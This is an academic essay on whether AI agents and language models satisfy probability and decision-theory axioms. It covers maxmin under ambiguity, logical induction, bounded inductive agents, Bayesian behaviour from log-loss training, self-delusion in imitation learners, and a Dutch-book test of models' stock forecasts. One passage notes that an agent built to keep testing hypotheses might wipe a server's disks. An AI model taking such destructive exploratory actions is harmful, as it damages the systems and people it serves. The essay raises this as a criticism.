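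In the urn, the agent's best guess gives each colour 1/3, so it is indifferent between betting on red and on black. When it learns that the ball is not yellow, it adopts the probability function on which the urn has no yellow balls and gives black 2/3, whereas conditionalizing its best guess would give 1/2. Suppose the agent also knows that at least 20 balls are black and at least 10 are yellow, and its best guess is 40 black and 20 yellow. Learning "not yellow" then raises its credence in black to 5/8, whereas conditionalizing would give 4/7. Suleymanov cites an experiment by Han Bleichrodt and colleagues in which about one in five subjects who were neutral about ambiguity violated dynamic consistency.

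The model is based on the correct intuition that "not yellow" suggests an urn with more black balls, but this doesn't justify betting on black. If every number of black balls from 0 to 60 is equally likely at the start, the news raises the expected number from 30 to about 35, yet the ball already drawn is still equally likely to be red or black. The higher expected number would matter for a second draw. Suleymanov offers the model mainly to explain how people depart from Bayes' rule, and it is more convincing as an explanation than as advice. It does show that a tester can't tell how an agent updates just by knowing whether it avoids unknown probabilities.

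### What a designer has to decide

Suppose the engineer's company installs a new type of server, and she knows only that between 10% and 40% of them are faulty. Restarting a server still has a utility of −10, and leaving a faulty one running has a utility of −40. A maxmin program calculates a utility of 0.4 × −40 = −16 for leaving the server alone, so it restarts the server. A program with a single credence of 0.2 in a fault calculates an expected utility of −8 and leaves the server running.

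The restart alone violates no axiom, since an expected utility maximiser with a credence of 0.4 would do the same. But suppose someone separately offers the maxmin program a ticket worth 40 units of utility if the server is faulty, in exchange for 10 units. The program values the ticket at 0.1 × 40 = 4 units and refuses. It has then acted as if the probability of a fault were above 0.25 in one choice and below 0.25 in the other. Savage's axioms rule out this pair of choices, but Gilboa and Schmeidler's allow it. Andrews, who proposes using such axioms to test and train language models, notes that some people might want ambiguity aversion in a system that faces genuine uncertainty, and that a test based on Savage's theory would penalise it.

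The engineer can also make an expected utility maximiser more cautious by giving lost data a utility of −60. At a credence of 0.2, leaving the server running is then worth −12, so the program restarts it. But it will also restart servers whose fault rate is known to be 20%. The maxmin program would leave those running, because a known fault rate gives only one expected utility, −8. If she wants extra caution only where the probabilities are unknown, she has to give up the sure-thing principle. She also has to choose the range of probabilities herself, and a range from 0 to 1 would make the maxmin program restart every server.

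Maxmin is therefore easier to defend for a program that makes isolated decisions, or whose designer can fix a complete plan in advance, than for an agent that gathers evidence over a long task. Such an agent might refuse a free diagnostic test because it expects to respond to the result in a way it now disapproves of.

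## What can be required of an agent with limited computing power?

All the agents discussed so far could work out everything that followed from their beliefs. They might be unsure whether a server was faulty or what colour ball someone would draw, but they were never unsure about mathematics. The probability axioms require a coherent agent to have a credence of 1 in every mathematical truth, because such a truth holds in every possibility. Philosophers call this requirement logical omniscience.

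Suppose the engineer wonders whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, an example from *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016). She hasn't calculated it and knows no shortcut, so she gives each of the ten digits a credence of 0.1. These credences are incoherent, though they seem sensible, because mathematics settles which digit is right and coherence requires a credence of 1 in that digit. As with the student's credence of 1/2 in a formula, a gambler who has worked out the answer is certain to profit from her. Her credences would be coherent if she had instead become certain of one digit for no reason and happened to be right.

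### Learning by thinking

A person may not know what a computer will output for either of two reasons. The input may depend on a coin toss that nobody has seen, in which case she has to look at the coin. Or she may know exactly what the program does but not have had time to work out the answer. This second kind is called logical uncertainty, and she can reduce it by thinking, without observing anything new. Conditionalization doesn't apply to it, because a coherent agent is already certain of whatever a correct calculation would show.

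The same problem arises in science. Astronomers had long known that Mercury's orbit shifts in a way that Newton's theory couldn't explain. When Einstein showed that general relativity predicts the shift, physicists took the shift as strong evidence for his theory. But they were already certain of the shift, so conditionalizing on it would have changed nothing. They had learned a logical fact, that the theory implied the shift.

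One remedy is to excuse an agent's violations until it has found the relevant proof. The philosopher Ian Hacking proposed a version of this in 1967. This would permit the engineer to have a credence of 0.1 in a 7, but it would also permit 0.9. *Dealing With Logical Omniscience* discusses four other approaches, including one in which agents may consider impossible worlds, where some mathematical truths are false. That approach allows her to be uncertain, but it doesn't determine how uncertain she should be.

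### How hard is coherence?

Even a fast computer may be unable to satisfy the axioms in practice. In the earlier example of a data centre with 50 components, an agent might have a long list of conditions such as "component 3 is faulty, or component 17 is sound, or component 40 is faulty". Checking whether any combination of faults meets every condition is an instance of the satisfiability problem. Every known method for solving this problem can take a time that grows exponentially with the number of components.

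Suppose a program assigns probability 1 to each condition on the list. Its credences are coherent exactly when at least one combination meets all the conditions, so a fast general test for coherence would solve the satisfiability problem quickly. Calculating exact probabilities is no easier. If each component independently has an even chance of being faulty, the probability that every condition holds is above zero exactly when some combination meets them all. Bayesian networks are a compact format for recording which facts depend directly on which, and in 1990 Gregory Cooper proved in this way that exact inference in them is at least as hard as satisfiability. The linear program for finding Dutch books avoids this difficulty only because its input already lists every possibility.

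These results concern the worst cases. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, note that Bayesian updating is feasible when the environment is small or highly structured. But no amount of computing power is enough for mathematics as a whole. An algorithm with coherent credences in every sentence of arithmetic would have to separate all the provable sentences from all the refutable ones, which no algorithm can do. As Demski and Garrabrant put it in *Embedded Agency* (2019), any computable beliefs about logic must leave something out.

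### Sentences as stocks

Garrabrant and colleagues replace the ban on Dutch books with a weaker requirement. They treat each mathematical sentence as a stock whose shares work like the $1 tickets in the betting argument, with the agent's credence as the price. Each day, a theorem prover outputs more proofs and the agent announces new prices.

A trader is a program that sees the prices so far and decides what to buy and sell. It must be efficient, meaning that its running time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. We value its holdings under every assignment of "true" and "false" to the sentences, provided the assignment fits the proofs published so far and the ordinary rules for "and", "or" and "not". Some of these assignments will be impossible, but nobody has proved it yet. A trader exploits the agent if the value of the trader's cash and shares, across all days and all these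 assignments, has a lower limit but no upper limit. An agent that no efficient trader exploits is a logical inductor.

For example, suppose the agent prices "1 + 1 = 2" at $0.50 every day, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader has never risked more than $5. From then on it gains $0.50 a day forever, so it exploits the agent.

Traders can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose a trader pays $5 for ten shares in A at $0.20 each and ten in B at $0.30 each. Once the theorem prover publishes a proof of "A or B", the shares are worth at least $10 under every remaining assignment of truth values. If the agent keeps offering those prices, the trader can repeat the purchase without limit.

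A trader's orders must also change continuously as prices change. Otherwise, traders would have reason to buy or sell the sentence "the price of this sentence is below $0.50" at every price. Below $0.50 the sentence is true, so they should buy it, and at $0.50 or above it is false, so they should sell it. If their orders change continuously from buying to selling, there is a price at which they do neither.

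### What a logical inductor learns

The criterion mentions only trading, but Garrabrant and colleagues derive many other properties from it:

- **Convergence.** The credence in each sentence settles towards a limit. If it kept falling below 0.4 and rising above 0.6, a trader could buy a share at the low price, sell it at the high price and repeat, gaining at least $0.20 each time.
- **Coherence in the limit.** The limiting credences agree with a probability function that gives every theorem 1 and every refutable sentence 0. Any lasting gap would allow a trader to make the same profit every day.
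- **Timely learning.** If an efficient program can write out a series of theorems, the agent's credence in the nth theorem on day n approaches 1, however long the proofs are.

As an example of timely learning, suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but there is no general proof of this. Running the program on a given input proves the claim for that input, but may take years. The agent eventually becomes confident about new inputs long before anyone can finish running the program on them. If it didn't, a trader could buy shares in these claims at a discount and profit when the proofs arrive.

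A related theorem covers the digits of π. Suppose no efficient method, even one that watches the agent's prices, can pick out a group of very distant digits in which 7 appears more or less often than one time in ten. The agent's credence that the next such digit is a 7 then approaches 0.1. If it kept pricing these claims at $0.05, a trader could buy them and gain an average of $0.05 a share. A logical inductor therefore learns to have the engineer's credence of 0.1 for digits it can't predict, although the probability axioms forbid that credence.

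Logical induction resembles the older derivations in this respect. Garrabrant and colleagues list 17 desiderata for reasoning about mathematics and design their algorithm to satisfy only two, that it be computable and hard to exploit. Ten others follow from these two. But the full list is inconsistent. One desideratum is that an agent's credence in a general claim should approach 1 as it checks more true instances of the claim. No computable method can both satisfy this and have coherent credences in the limit, so logical inductors do not satisfy it.

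Levine suggests using such credences when one program has to decide whether to cooperate with another. The first program may be able to read the second's code but not yet have a proof of what the second will do. A logical inductor would give the first program a credence to act on in the meantime.

### Building one, and why it is too slow

The algorithm first lists all the efficient traders. It makes copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on, and scales down their trades so that no copy can lose more than its budget. It then combines the copies into one large trader, giving the kth trader's copy with budget b a weight of 2^(−k−b). These weights limit the combined trader's total loss to $2. If any single trader could exploit the agent, the combined trader could too.

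Each day, the algorithm sets prices at which the combined trader can gain almost nothing. Because the trader's orders change continuously with prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that at some prices the trader buys only shares that cost $1 and sells only shares that cost $0. It can't profit from these trades, whichever sentences are true. The algorithm approximates such prices closely enough to limit the trader's gain on day n to 2^(−n) dollars. The trader's total gain is therefore at most $1, so neither it nor any of the traders inside it can exploit the agent.

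This proves that logical inductors exist, but Garrabrant and colleagues state that the inductors aren't meant for practical use. The algorithm finds its prices by trying one list of fractions after another. For each list, it checks the combined trader's gain under every assignment of "true" and "false" to the sentences being traded, and the number of assignments doubles with each extra sentence. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that the theory doesn't provide useful estimates of how much computation a reasoner needs for a given task.

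Even with a faster algorithm, we couldn't always predict when the learning will happen. Suppose we could calculate, for any sentence and any margin, a day after which the credence must stay within that margin of 1 if the sentence is provable. A logical inductor's credence in an unprovable sentence always has a limit below 1, so for a small enough margin, the credence would eventually be outside the margin after the calculated day, and we would know the sentence was unprovable. By searching for proofs at the same time, we could determine whether any given sentence is provable, but no algorithm can do this for every sentence.

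The criterion also places no restriction on what the agent believes on any particular day. If we replaced a logical inductor's prices for the first million days with random numbers, it would still be a logical inductor, because a trader can make only a finite profit in a million days. The criterion is therefore almost useless for testing an existing system. A tester who finds that a system has a credence of 0.9 that a digit is 7 can't show that it violates the criterion, just as a tester can't fault a coherent prior after a limited amount of evidence.

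### Making decisions

An agent also has to choose between options, and it can't do this by simply combining a logical inductor's credences with utilities. It would need credences about what would happen if it took an option it always refuses, and experience would never correct those credences. Oesterheld and colleagues avoid this problem by judging an agent only on the rewards it actually receives.

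In their theory, an agent faces an endless series of decision problems. In each one it picks an option, estimates its reward and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. It also considers a set of hypotheses, such as all those that a program can compute within some time limit. Each hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent is a boundedly rational inductive agent, or BRIA, if it meets two requirements:

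- **No overestimation.** In the long run, its average estimate is no higher than its average reward.
- **Coverage.** If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent must have good reason to reject it. It must keep testing the hypothesis by following its recommendation, and the rewards in these tests must fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

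Suppose that in every round the agent can take a guaranteed 0.6 or bet on a distant binary digit of π, which pays 1 if the digit is 1 and 0 otherwise. The only guidance Bayesian decision theory gives is to calculate the digit. A BRIA has to consider the hypothesis that recommends taking the 0.6 and predicts a reward of 0.6. This prediction is always correct, so the agent can't go on rejecting the hypothesis, and its estimate must eventually stay at 0.6 or above. Since it can't overestimate, its average reward must also reach 0.6. If it can't predict the digits, betting on them pays only 0.5 on average, so it must take the 0.6 in almost every round. If the guaranteed payment were 0.4, hypotheses that recommend betting and predict a reward of 0.49 or 0.499 would underestimate the average reward, and the agent would have to learn to bet.

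Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a BRIA needs only slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it considers. Their construction holds an auction in each round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the limit of its wealth. The winner pays its bid, chooses the agent's action and keeps the reward. Hypotheses that promise too much lose money, but a small allowance eventually gives them another chance.

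### Choices that depend on the agent's own choice

Logical omniscience can lead to a contradiction when an agent reasons about itself. In one of Oesterheld and colleagues' examples, option A gives a reward of 0.5. Option B gives a reward of 1 if the agent's program chooses A in this same problem, and 0 otherwise. A logically omniscient agent knows what it will choose. If it knows it will choose A, then B is worth 1, so it should choose B. If it knows it will choose B, then B is worth 0, so it should choose A. No agent can both know its choice in this problem and choose the option it knows to be better.

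A BRIA faces no such contradiction. The hypothesis "take A and receive 0.5" always proves correct, while B yields nothing whenever the agent takes it. The agent therefore learns to choose A in almost every round. B would have yielded 1 in each round where the agent chose A, but the agent could never have collected that reward, because choosing B would have made it worth nothing. Oesterheld and colleagues seem right to leave that reward out when assessing the agent.

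The same reasoning applies to Newcomb's problem, which philosophers have long disputed. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if it predicted that the agent would leave behind a second box containing a thousand dollars. Some philosophers would take both boxes, since the contents are already fixed. A BRIA learns to take only the closed box, because agents that do this get the million.

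The theory leaves much else open. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that two BRIAs could learn to cooperate almost always, but the theorem also allows the two agents to end up defecting almost always. As with logical induction, the guarantees apply only in the long run, so an agent that had never seen a bet on the digits of π could start by betting on them at any odds.

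The coverage requirement also means that the agent must keep testing a hypothesis that predicts a reward of 1 for wiping a server's disks, even if the tests become very rare. The theory counts only the reward in the current round, but in a real data centre a single test could do unacceptable harm.

Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, instead have the designer look for the program that performs best among those a given machine can run. This doesn't require an endless series of decisions, but the designer, rather than the agent, must solve the hard problem of finding the best program, and needs to know what environment the program will face.

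### Is it better to be less incoherent?

An agent that can't be fully coherent might still try to come close. Julia Staffel's book *Unsettled Thoughts* (2019) argues that this is worthwhile because less irrational credences are generally more accurate and better guides to action.

Suppose the monitoring program with credences of 0.2 and 0.7 moves only halfway to the nearest coherent pair, to 0.225 and 0.725. Its Brier score falls from 1.13 to about 1.126 if the server is faulty and from 0.13 to about 0.126 if it isn't. The largest profit a gambler can guarantee per dollar staked also halves, from $0.05 to $0.025. In *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value*, Konek summarises Staffel's general result that, for any incoherent credences, some step towards coherence is certain to improve accuracy and reduce the possible sure loss. He thinks the argument needs a small change,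 because the amount a gambler could win doesn't directly measure how well credences guide an agent's other decisions.

Only some steps have this guarantee. De Bona and Staffel show in *Graded Incoherence for Accuracy-Firsters* that reducing incoherence and increasing accuracy are compatible but not equivalent goals. An agent can remove an inconsistency in a way that is certain to make its credences less accurate. Suppose A and B are both theorems, but the agent has proved neither and has a credence of 0.9 in A and 0.3 in B. It then discovers that each implies the other, so they should have the same credence.

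| Repair | Credence in A | Credence in B | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.50 |
| Lower A to match B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.98 |
| Move both to the average | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.32 |
| Raise B to match A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.02 |

All three repairs remove the inconsistency that the agent has noticed. Lowering the credence in A nearly doubles the error, and because A and B are theorems, this repair wouldn't have helped in any possible situation. But the coherent credences are 1 and 1, and the largest gap between them and the agent's credences is 0.7 both before and after the repair. This gap is the measure that matches the gambler's guaranteed profit, so an agent that tracked only the gap wouldn't notice the increase in error.

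If the agent knows only that A and B are equivalent, averaging their probabilities is the safe choice, because it lowers the Brier score by 0.18 whether the two sentences are true or false. But if the 0.9 came from months of work on A and the 0.3 was a quick guess about B, raising B's probability is more reasonable, even though it would increase the error if both sentences were false.

Measuring distance from full coherence can also reward luck. The engineer who gave each possible value of a digit of π a credence of 0.1 is 0.9 away from coherence on the largest-gap measure, while the monitoring program is only 0.05 away. Someone who was certain of the right digit for no reason would score perfectly. It makes more sense to judge the engineer only by constraints she could be expected to recognise, such as the fact that exactly one of the ten digits is right. Her credences meet this constraint,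 but giving each digit 0.2 would violate it.

The probability axioms apply equally to an obvious implication and to one that takes a century to prove, so a tester has to decide separately which constraints an agent should recognise. The tester can reasonably expect any agent that understands the words to see that "faulty" and "not faulty" can't both be true, but not to know that two unproved theorems are equivalent.

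## Does training push an agent towards the axioms?

A language model's developers choose the measure of error that training reduces, though they don't write Bayes' rule into the model. In the first stage of training, when the model learns to predict text, this measure is log loss. If the model gives probability s to the token that comes next, its loss is −log s. This is the logarithmic score, a proper scoring rule, so a model gets the lowest average loss by giving each token its true probability of following the text so far. Under certain conditions, a model that did this perfectly would behave as if it conditionalized.

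### How log loss rewards Bayesian prediction

Let r be the true probability of each possible text and s the probability the model gives it. As Levine explains, the average loss splits into two parts:

average of −log s = entropy of r + divergence of s from r.

The entropy is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the average of log(r/s). It is never negative, and is zero only when the model's probabilities, s, equal the true ones, r. Training can therefore lower the loss only by bringing s closer to r.

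Suppose the training data are alert logs from a fleet in which 20% of the servers are faulty. Each log covers one server and records whether an alert fired at each check, which happens with probability 0.9 if the server is faulty and 0.3 if it is healthy. No log states which kind of server it came from. The best forecast for the first check is 0.42. Among the logs that begin with an alert, 3/7 come from faulty servers, so the proportion in which a second alert follows is

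3/7 × 0.9 + 4/7 × 0.3 = 0.557.

A network that ignored the first alert and repeated 0.42 would have an average loss of about 1.045 bits at this point, where one bit is the loss from giving probability 1/2 to what then happens. The lowest possible average loss is the entropy, 0.991 bits, which the network reaches only if it outputs 0.557. An agent would get the same number if it conditionalized on the first alert, then averaged the two alert rates, weighted by its new credences.

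Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, give the general argument. Suppose each training sequence comes from a source θ, chosen with probability P(θ). Over many sources, a sequence x then appears with probability P(x), the sum of P(θ) × P(x | θ). The divergence is zero only if the network gives every sequence that probability, and in that case its forecasts satisfy

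P(next | past) = the sum over θ of P(θ | past) × P(next | θ, past).

The frequencies of the sources in training act as the prior, and the network behaves as if it updated that prior with each new token. It doesn't have to store anything that represents "faulty". For short logs, a table of how often an alert follows each possible past would predict just as well.

*Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) sets out two conditions for this result. Some setting of the network's weights must produce the ideal forecasts, and training must find it. Neither is guaranteed for a real network.

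### How closely do trained networks match?

The first careful tests used small networks and problems with known Bayesian solutions. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) trained networks with memory on ten prediction tasks and four bandit tasks, in which an agent repeatedly picks one of two options with unknown average rewards. The networks' forecasts were almost indistinguishable from the Bayesian ones, and in the bandit tasks the networks earned nearly as much as the optimal agent. Their internal states matched less well. Mikulik and colleagues could translate a network's states into the Bayesian agent's, but the reverse translation sometimes failed. They suspect that the networks stored unnecessary detail, such as the order of coin flips.

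*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) applies the idea to in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. It proposes that the model infers a hidden concept that the examples share. Networks trained on the paper's small artificial dataset learned from examples, but the order of the examples affected the results. An agent that treated the examples as independent given the concept would reach the same conclusion whatever their order.

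In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) studied transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They trained one on tosses of coins that land heads with probability 0.2 or 0.8, and another on tosses of coins whose probability of heads was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. On 256 tosses of a 0.2 or 0.8 coin, the first transformer's total loss was 2.293 bits lower than the second's. For exact Bayesian predictors with the same two priors, the difference was 2.290 bits.

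In a harder task, each symbol stood for a pair of independent components, under a code that changed with every sequence. After 1,024 symbols, small transformers' loss was about 0.14 bits per symbol higher than that of a predictor that knew the source. For larger transformers with more training, the gap was 0.040 bits, close to the Bayesian predictor's 0.038. How closely a transformer matches the Bayesian predictor therefore depends on its size and how much it is trained, as one would expect from the two conditions.

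*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) describes similar findings by Reuter and colleagues, whose transformers often came close to standard methods for calculating posteriors on both real-world and artificial data. But such comparisons need a statistical model for which the Bayesian answer can be calculated. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) points out that nobody knows the correct posterior for natural language, so studies of ordinary text can't separate Bayesian computation from learned shortcuts. Feder and Urbanke acknowledge that even on artificial data, a matching loss doesn't prove that a network computes a posterior.

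### Where the guarantee stops

The ideal predictor is ideal only for sequences like those in training. Suppose the engineer gives the alert-log network logs from a new type of server, on which alerts fire 60% of the time. Each alert multiplies the odds of a fault by 3, and each check without one divides them by 7, so ten checks with six alerts multiply the odds by about 0.3. The ideal predictor for the old fleet therefore becomes increasingly certain that the new server is healthy, and its forecast chance of an alert settles at 30%, although the true rate is 60%.

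Feder and Urbanke produced this kind of failure by shuffling the labels of the symbols, which made the sources unlike any in training. For one group of these sources, they calculated that a Bayesian predictor would have a permanent extra loss of 2.237 bits per symbol. After 1,024 symbols, the transformer's extra loss was 2.309 bits per symbol, so it still behaved much like a Bayesian whose prior excluded the true source. Training doesn't guarantee even this resemblance, because it rarely penalises a network for its forecasts on sequences unlike its training data.

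Ordinary text raises a different problem. It comes from many authors, and log loss rewards predicting what they write, whether or not it is true. If most people who write answers to the Linda problem choose "bank teller and active feminist", the ideal predictor gives that answer the higher probability. Its credences about text can be coherent even though the answer it outputs breaks a rule of probability. An ideal predictor also infers from the prompt what sort of author is probably writing, so it may answer the same question differently when the prompt is written carefully than when it is written carelessly.

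Training also averages the loss over separate sequences, without comparing one conversation with another. A model might output 0.2 for "faulty" in one conversation and 0.7 for "not faulty" in the next, which don't add up to 1. Yet each number may be the best prediction of how that conversation would continue. Because the same weights produce both answers, the model may become more consistent as a side effect, but the loss doesn't reward consistency. Andrews proposes a penalty on a gambler's guaranteed profit, which would add a comparison between conversations.

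Later stages of training replace log loss with other objectives. Suppose developers reward a model for correctly answering whether a server is faulty after one alert. If the model answers "faulty" 3/7 of the time and "healthy" 4/7 of the time, it is right in 25 out of 49 cases. If it always answers "healthy", it is right in 28. The reward therefore pushes the probability of the token "healthy" towards 1. This is a sensible way to answer, but the token's probability no longer measures a credence. Levine adds that a model trained on a reward often doesn't adopt that reward as its goal, especially in conditions unlike those of its training.

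Developers can also train agents to violate the axioms. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) observes that the usual way of training an agent on many tasks makes it indifferent to risk and ambiguity, as expected utility theory requires if utility is proportional to reward. Changing the training procedure produced agents that are sensitive to both. Training pushes agents towards whatever behaviour its objective rewards, and that behaviour may not satisfy the independence axiom.

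### Mistaking a guess for knowledge

Even a perfect predictor can go wrong when it starts to choose actions. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model learns from records of the expert's games, which don't show where the prize is until the expert opens a box. The model correctly predicts that the expert will open each box with probability 1/2 and, once the expert opens box 1, correctly predicts a prize with certainty.

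Now suppose the model plays the game itself by drawing an action from its forecast, and it draws box 1. If it treats this choice as it treated the expert's, it again predicts a prize with certainty, although the true probability is 1/2. It has in effect inferred from its own random choice that it knew where the prize was. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion.

Their correction is to treat the model's own action as an intervention, meaning a change made from outside the process that the model learned to predict. Let θ be the hidden fact, a the action and o the result. The two ways of updating are:

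- **Action as evidence:** P(θ | a, o) is proportional to P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a).
- **Action as intervention:** P(θ | do(a), o) is proportional to P(θ) × P(o | θ, a).

The second formula leaves out P(a | θ), the probability that an informed expert would have chosen a. The model therefore uses only the contents of the box, and not the choice of box, as evidence of where the prize is.

Whether a model treats its own actions as evidence or as interventions can reverse the effect of a failure. In another of Ortega and colleagues' examples, an expert picks the best of five options with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. The best option pays out with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. Suppose a model imitating the expert tries option 3 and wins nothing. If it treats its choice as evidence, the choice multiplies the odds of option 3 against each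 other option by 6, and the failure multiplies them by 1/3, so its credence that option 3 is best rises from 1/5 to 1/3. If it treats the choice as an intervention, only the failure counts, and the credence falls to 1/13. In one simulation, a model that treated its actions as evidence chose option 3 in 19 of 20 rounds, although option 1 was the best. In all three simulations with interventions, the model came to favour option 1.

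The mistake here, as in the Monty Hall puzzle, comes from ignoring how the evidence was produced, not from conditionalization. "An informed expert opened box 1" and "I opened box 1 at random" are different pieces of evidence.

A language model can make the same error because its output becomes part of the text it continues. If it guesses that a server is faulty and writes this down, it may then predict as if a technician had inspected the server and found the fault. The error is small when the rest of the text already shows whether the server is faulty. When it doesn't, one remedy is what Ortega and colleagues call counterfactual teaching. The model acts, an expert reveals what they would have done in its place, and the loss depends on the probability the model gave to the expert's choice. More recordings of experts can't replace this feedback, since they show only what followed from the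 choices those experts made. Training the model on the rewards from its own actions can also help, as it did for Mikulik and colleagues' bandit agents.

### Agents that succeed at tasks

Other theorems start from an agent's success at a task. The complete class theorem, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, concerns policies that no other policy dominates. The engineer has four simple policies for responding to a single check, with the following average utilities.

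| Policy | If faulty | If healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Always restart | −10 | −10 |
| Restart after an alert | −13 | −3 |
| Restart only if there is no alert | −37 | −7 |
| Never restart | −40 | 0 |

The third policy is worse than the second in both cases. Each of the other three is best for some prior. Never restarting is best if the prior probability of a fault is below 0.1, restarting after an alert is best between 0.1 and 0.7, and always restarting is best above 0.7.

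We can see why this holds generally by plotting each policy as a point whose coordinates are its two utilities. Choosing between policies at random gives the points between them, so the available results form a polygon. At any undominated point, we can draw a line that touches the polygon without cutting through it, and the line's slope gives a prior for which the policy is best. The same argument works in more dimensions when there are more states.

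If training removed every dominated policy, the remaining agent would therefore act as if it conditionalized on some prior. But that prior may be badly wrong. An agent that never restarts a server is undominated even when most of the fleet is faulty. The agent also doesn't need credences. "Restart after an alert" is the best policy for any prior between 0.1 and 0.7, and a one-line script can follow it without calculating a credence such as 3/7.

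Such a script works because the task never changes. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that an agent able to achieve many different goals must contain much more information. They assume an environment with finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and fixed probabilities of moving between them. The agent sees the current state in full and doesn't randomise. For every goal with up to n steps, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Its choices then determine each transition probability P with an error of at most

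√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.8, goals of up to 101 steps and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.06.

The proof shows how to extract these numbers without looking inside the agent. Suppose an observer wants to find the probability that restarting a crashed server works. The observer gives the agent a goal that it can meet in either of two ways: at most k of the next 100 restarts succeed, or more than k do. The agent's first action commits it to one of them, and a competent agent usually commits to the more likely one. If its choice switches when k is about 80, restarts work about 80% of the time.

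The result doesn't apply to agents that pursue only immediate goals. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work. Richens and colleagues prove that its choices don't reveal the probabilities. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the main theorem to agents that randomise, provided that δ is below 1/2, and to agents that see only part of the environment.

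An agent that also keeps succeeding after many changes to its environment must contain an approximate causal model, according to an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt that Levine describes. Levine illustrates the theorem with a thermostat, which would make a cold room colder if someone rewired it to an air conditioner.

These theorems assume competence instead of axioms about preferences, so they are more informative about the world than Savage's theorem, which can assign beliefs even to an agent that acts at random. But "contain" has a weak meaning here, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that "world model" is also ambiguous. Richens and colleagues show that an observer could recover the probabilities from the agent's choices, but not that the agent uses them to plan. Their theorem also doesn't show that training will produce such a competent agent,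 or that the agent's answers to questions will agree with the probabilities implied by its choices.

### Would competition remove exploitable behaviour?

Levine's suggestion that competition favours agents resembling utility maximisers relies on a different pressure, the losses that agents suffer after training. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) lists the conditions that must hold before such losses change an agent. The agent must be able to detect the inconsistency in its preferences, and the likely loss must be large enough to matter. The agent must also respond by changing its preferences, instead of concluding that a series of individually attractive trades was worth the money, and it must be able to make that change. Developers could make the change instead, but they would be trying to make the agent do what they want, which is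 not quite the same as making it consistent. AI Impacts concludes that the pressure exists but may often be too weak to matter.

This seems right. Competition removes behaviour that somebody actually exploits. If traders kept charging the purchasing program $3 to trade in a circle, its owner could forbid it to buy back a contract it had just given up, which would stop the losses but leave the circular preferences in place. The program's success in the market also depends on its overall results. If its forecasts save $1,000 a day, the program will outcompete a perfectly consistent rival with poor forecasts, even if it loses $3 a day to traders.

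An AI system that can inspect and modify itself would meet more of AI Impacts' conditions. If it had treated a red ball as worth anything from ten to fifteen blue ones, AI Impacts expects it to settle on a figure such as twelve and then pursue much the same goals with less waste. That is plausible if the agent decides to make its preferences complete. But Petersen's theorem shows that an agent can avoid sure losses with incomplete preferences, so avoiding those losses doesn't by itself give it a reason to complete them.

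To test whether being exploited in training pushes an agent towards the axioms, researchers could train two copies of an agent on the same tasks but let only one meet traders who exploit inconsistencies. They would then test both copies on unfamiliar kinds of choices. If the copy that met the traders were harder to exploit there too, this would be good evidence that the exploitation had made it more consistent. If it had improved only on the trades it met in training, it would probably have just learned to avoid those trades. Finding that each generation of models violates the axioms less often than the last would not be enough, because newer models are also better at arithmetic and may have read more about the famous paradoxes.

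Researchers could also compare violations by how much the agent loses from them. If losses drive the change, training should first remove the inconsistencies that cause large losses and leave harmless ones alone. Better general reasoning should reduce both. In either experiment, researchers would have to specify what the agent values before the test. Otherwise, someone could always find a utility function under which the agent wanted to make the losing trades.

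## Are language models' probabilities coherent?

A researcher can test whether a language model's probabilities are coherent by asking it for the probabilities of many related events and checking whether a gambler could use the answers to make a Dutch book. In September 2026, Andrews and Sarkar ran this test on stock-return forecasts from 15 language models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.

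### Fourteen questions about one stock

Each prompt gives a stock's daily returns over the previous 60 trading days, divided by their standard deviation, but not the company's name. The next day's return, on the same scale, falls into one of four bins: below −1, from −1 to 0, from 0 to 1, or 1 and above. Combining the bins gives 14 events that are neither certain nor impossible. Andrews and Sarkar asked about each event in a separate session, as different users might, so the model couldn't see its other answers. They did this for 100 pairs of a stock and a date in late 2025.

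In one especially incoherent set of answers, the probability was 0.4000 for a return from −1 to 0, 0.3833 for a return from 0 to 1, and 0.8167 for a return from −1 to 1. The two parts add up to 0.7833, which is 0.0334 less than the whole. A gambler can buy a third of a ticket on each part and sell a third of a ticket on the whole. Whatever the stock does, his winnings equal his payout, so he keeps a third of 0.0334, or about 0.011 per unit staked.

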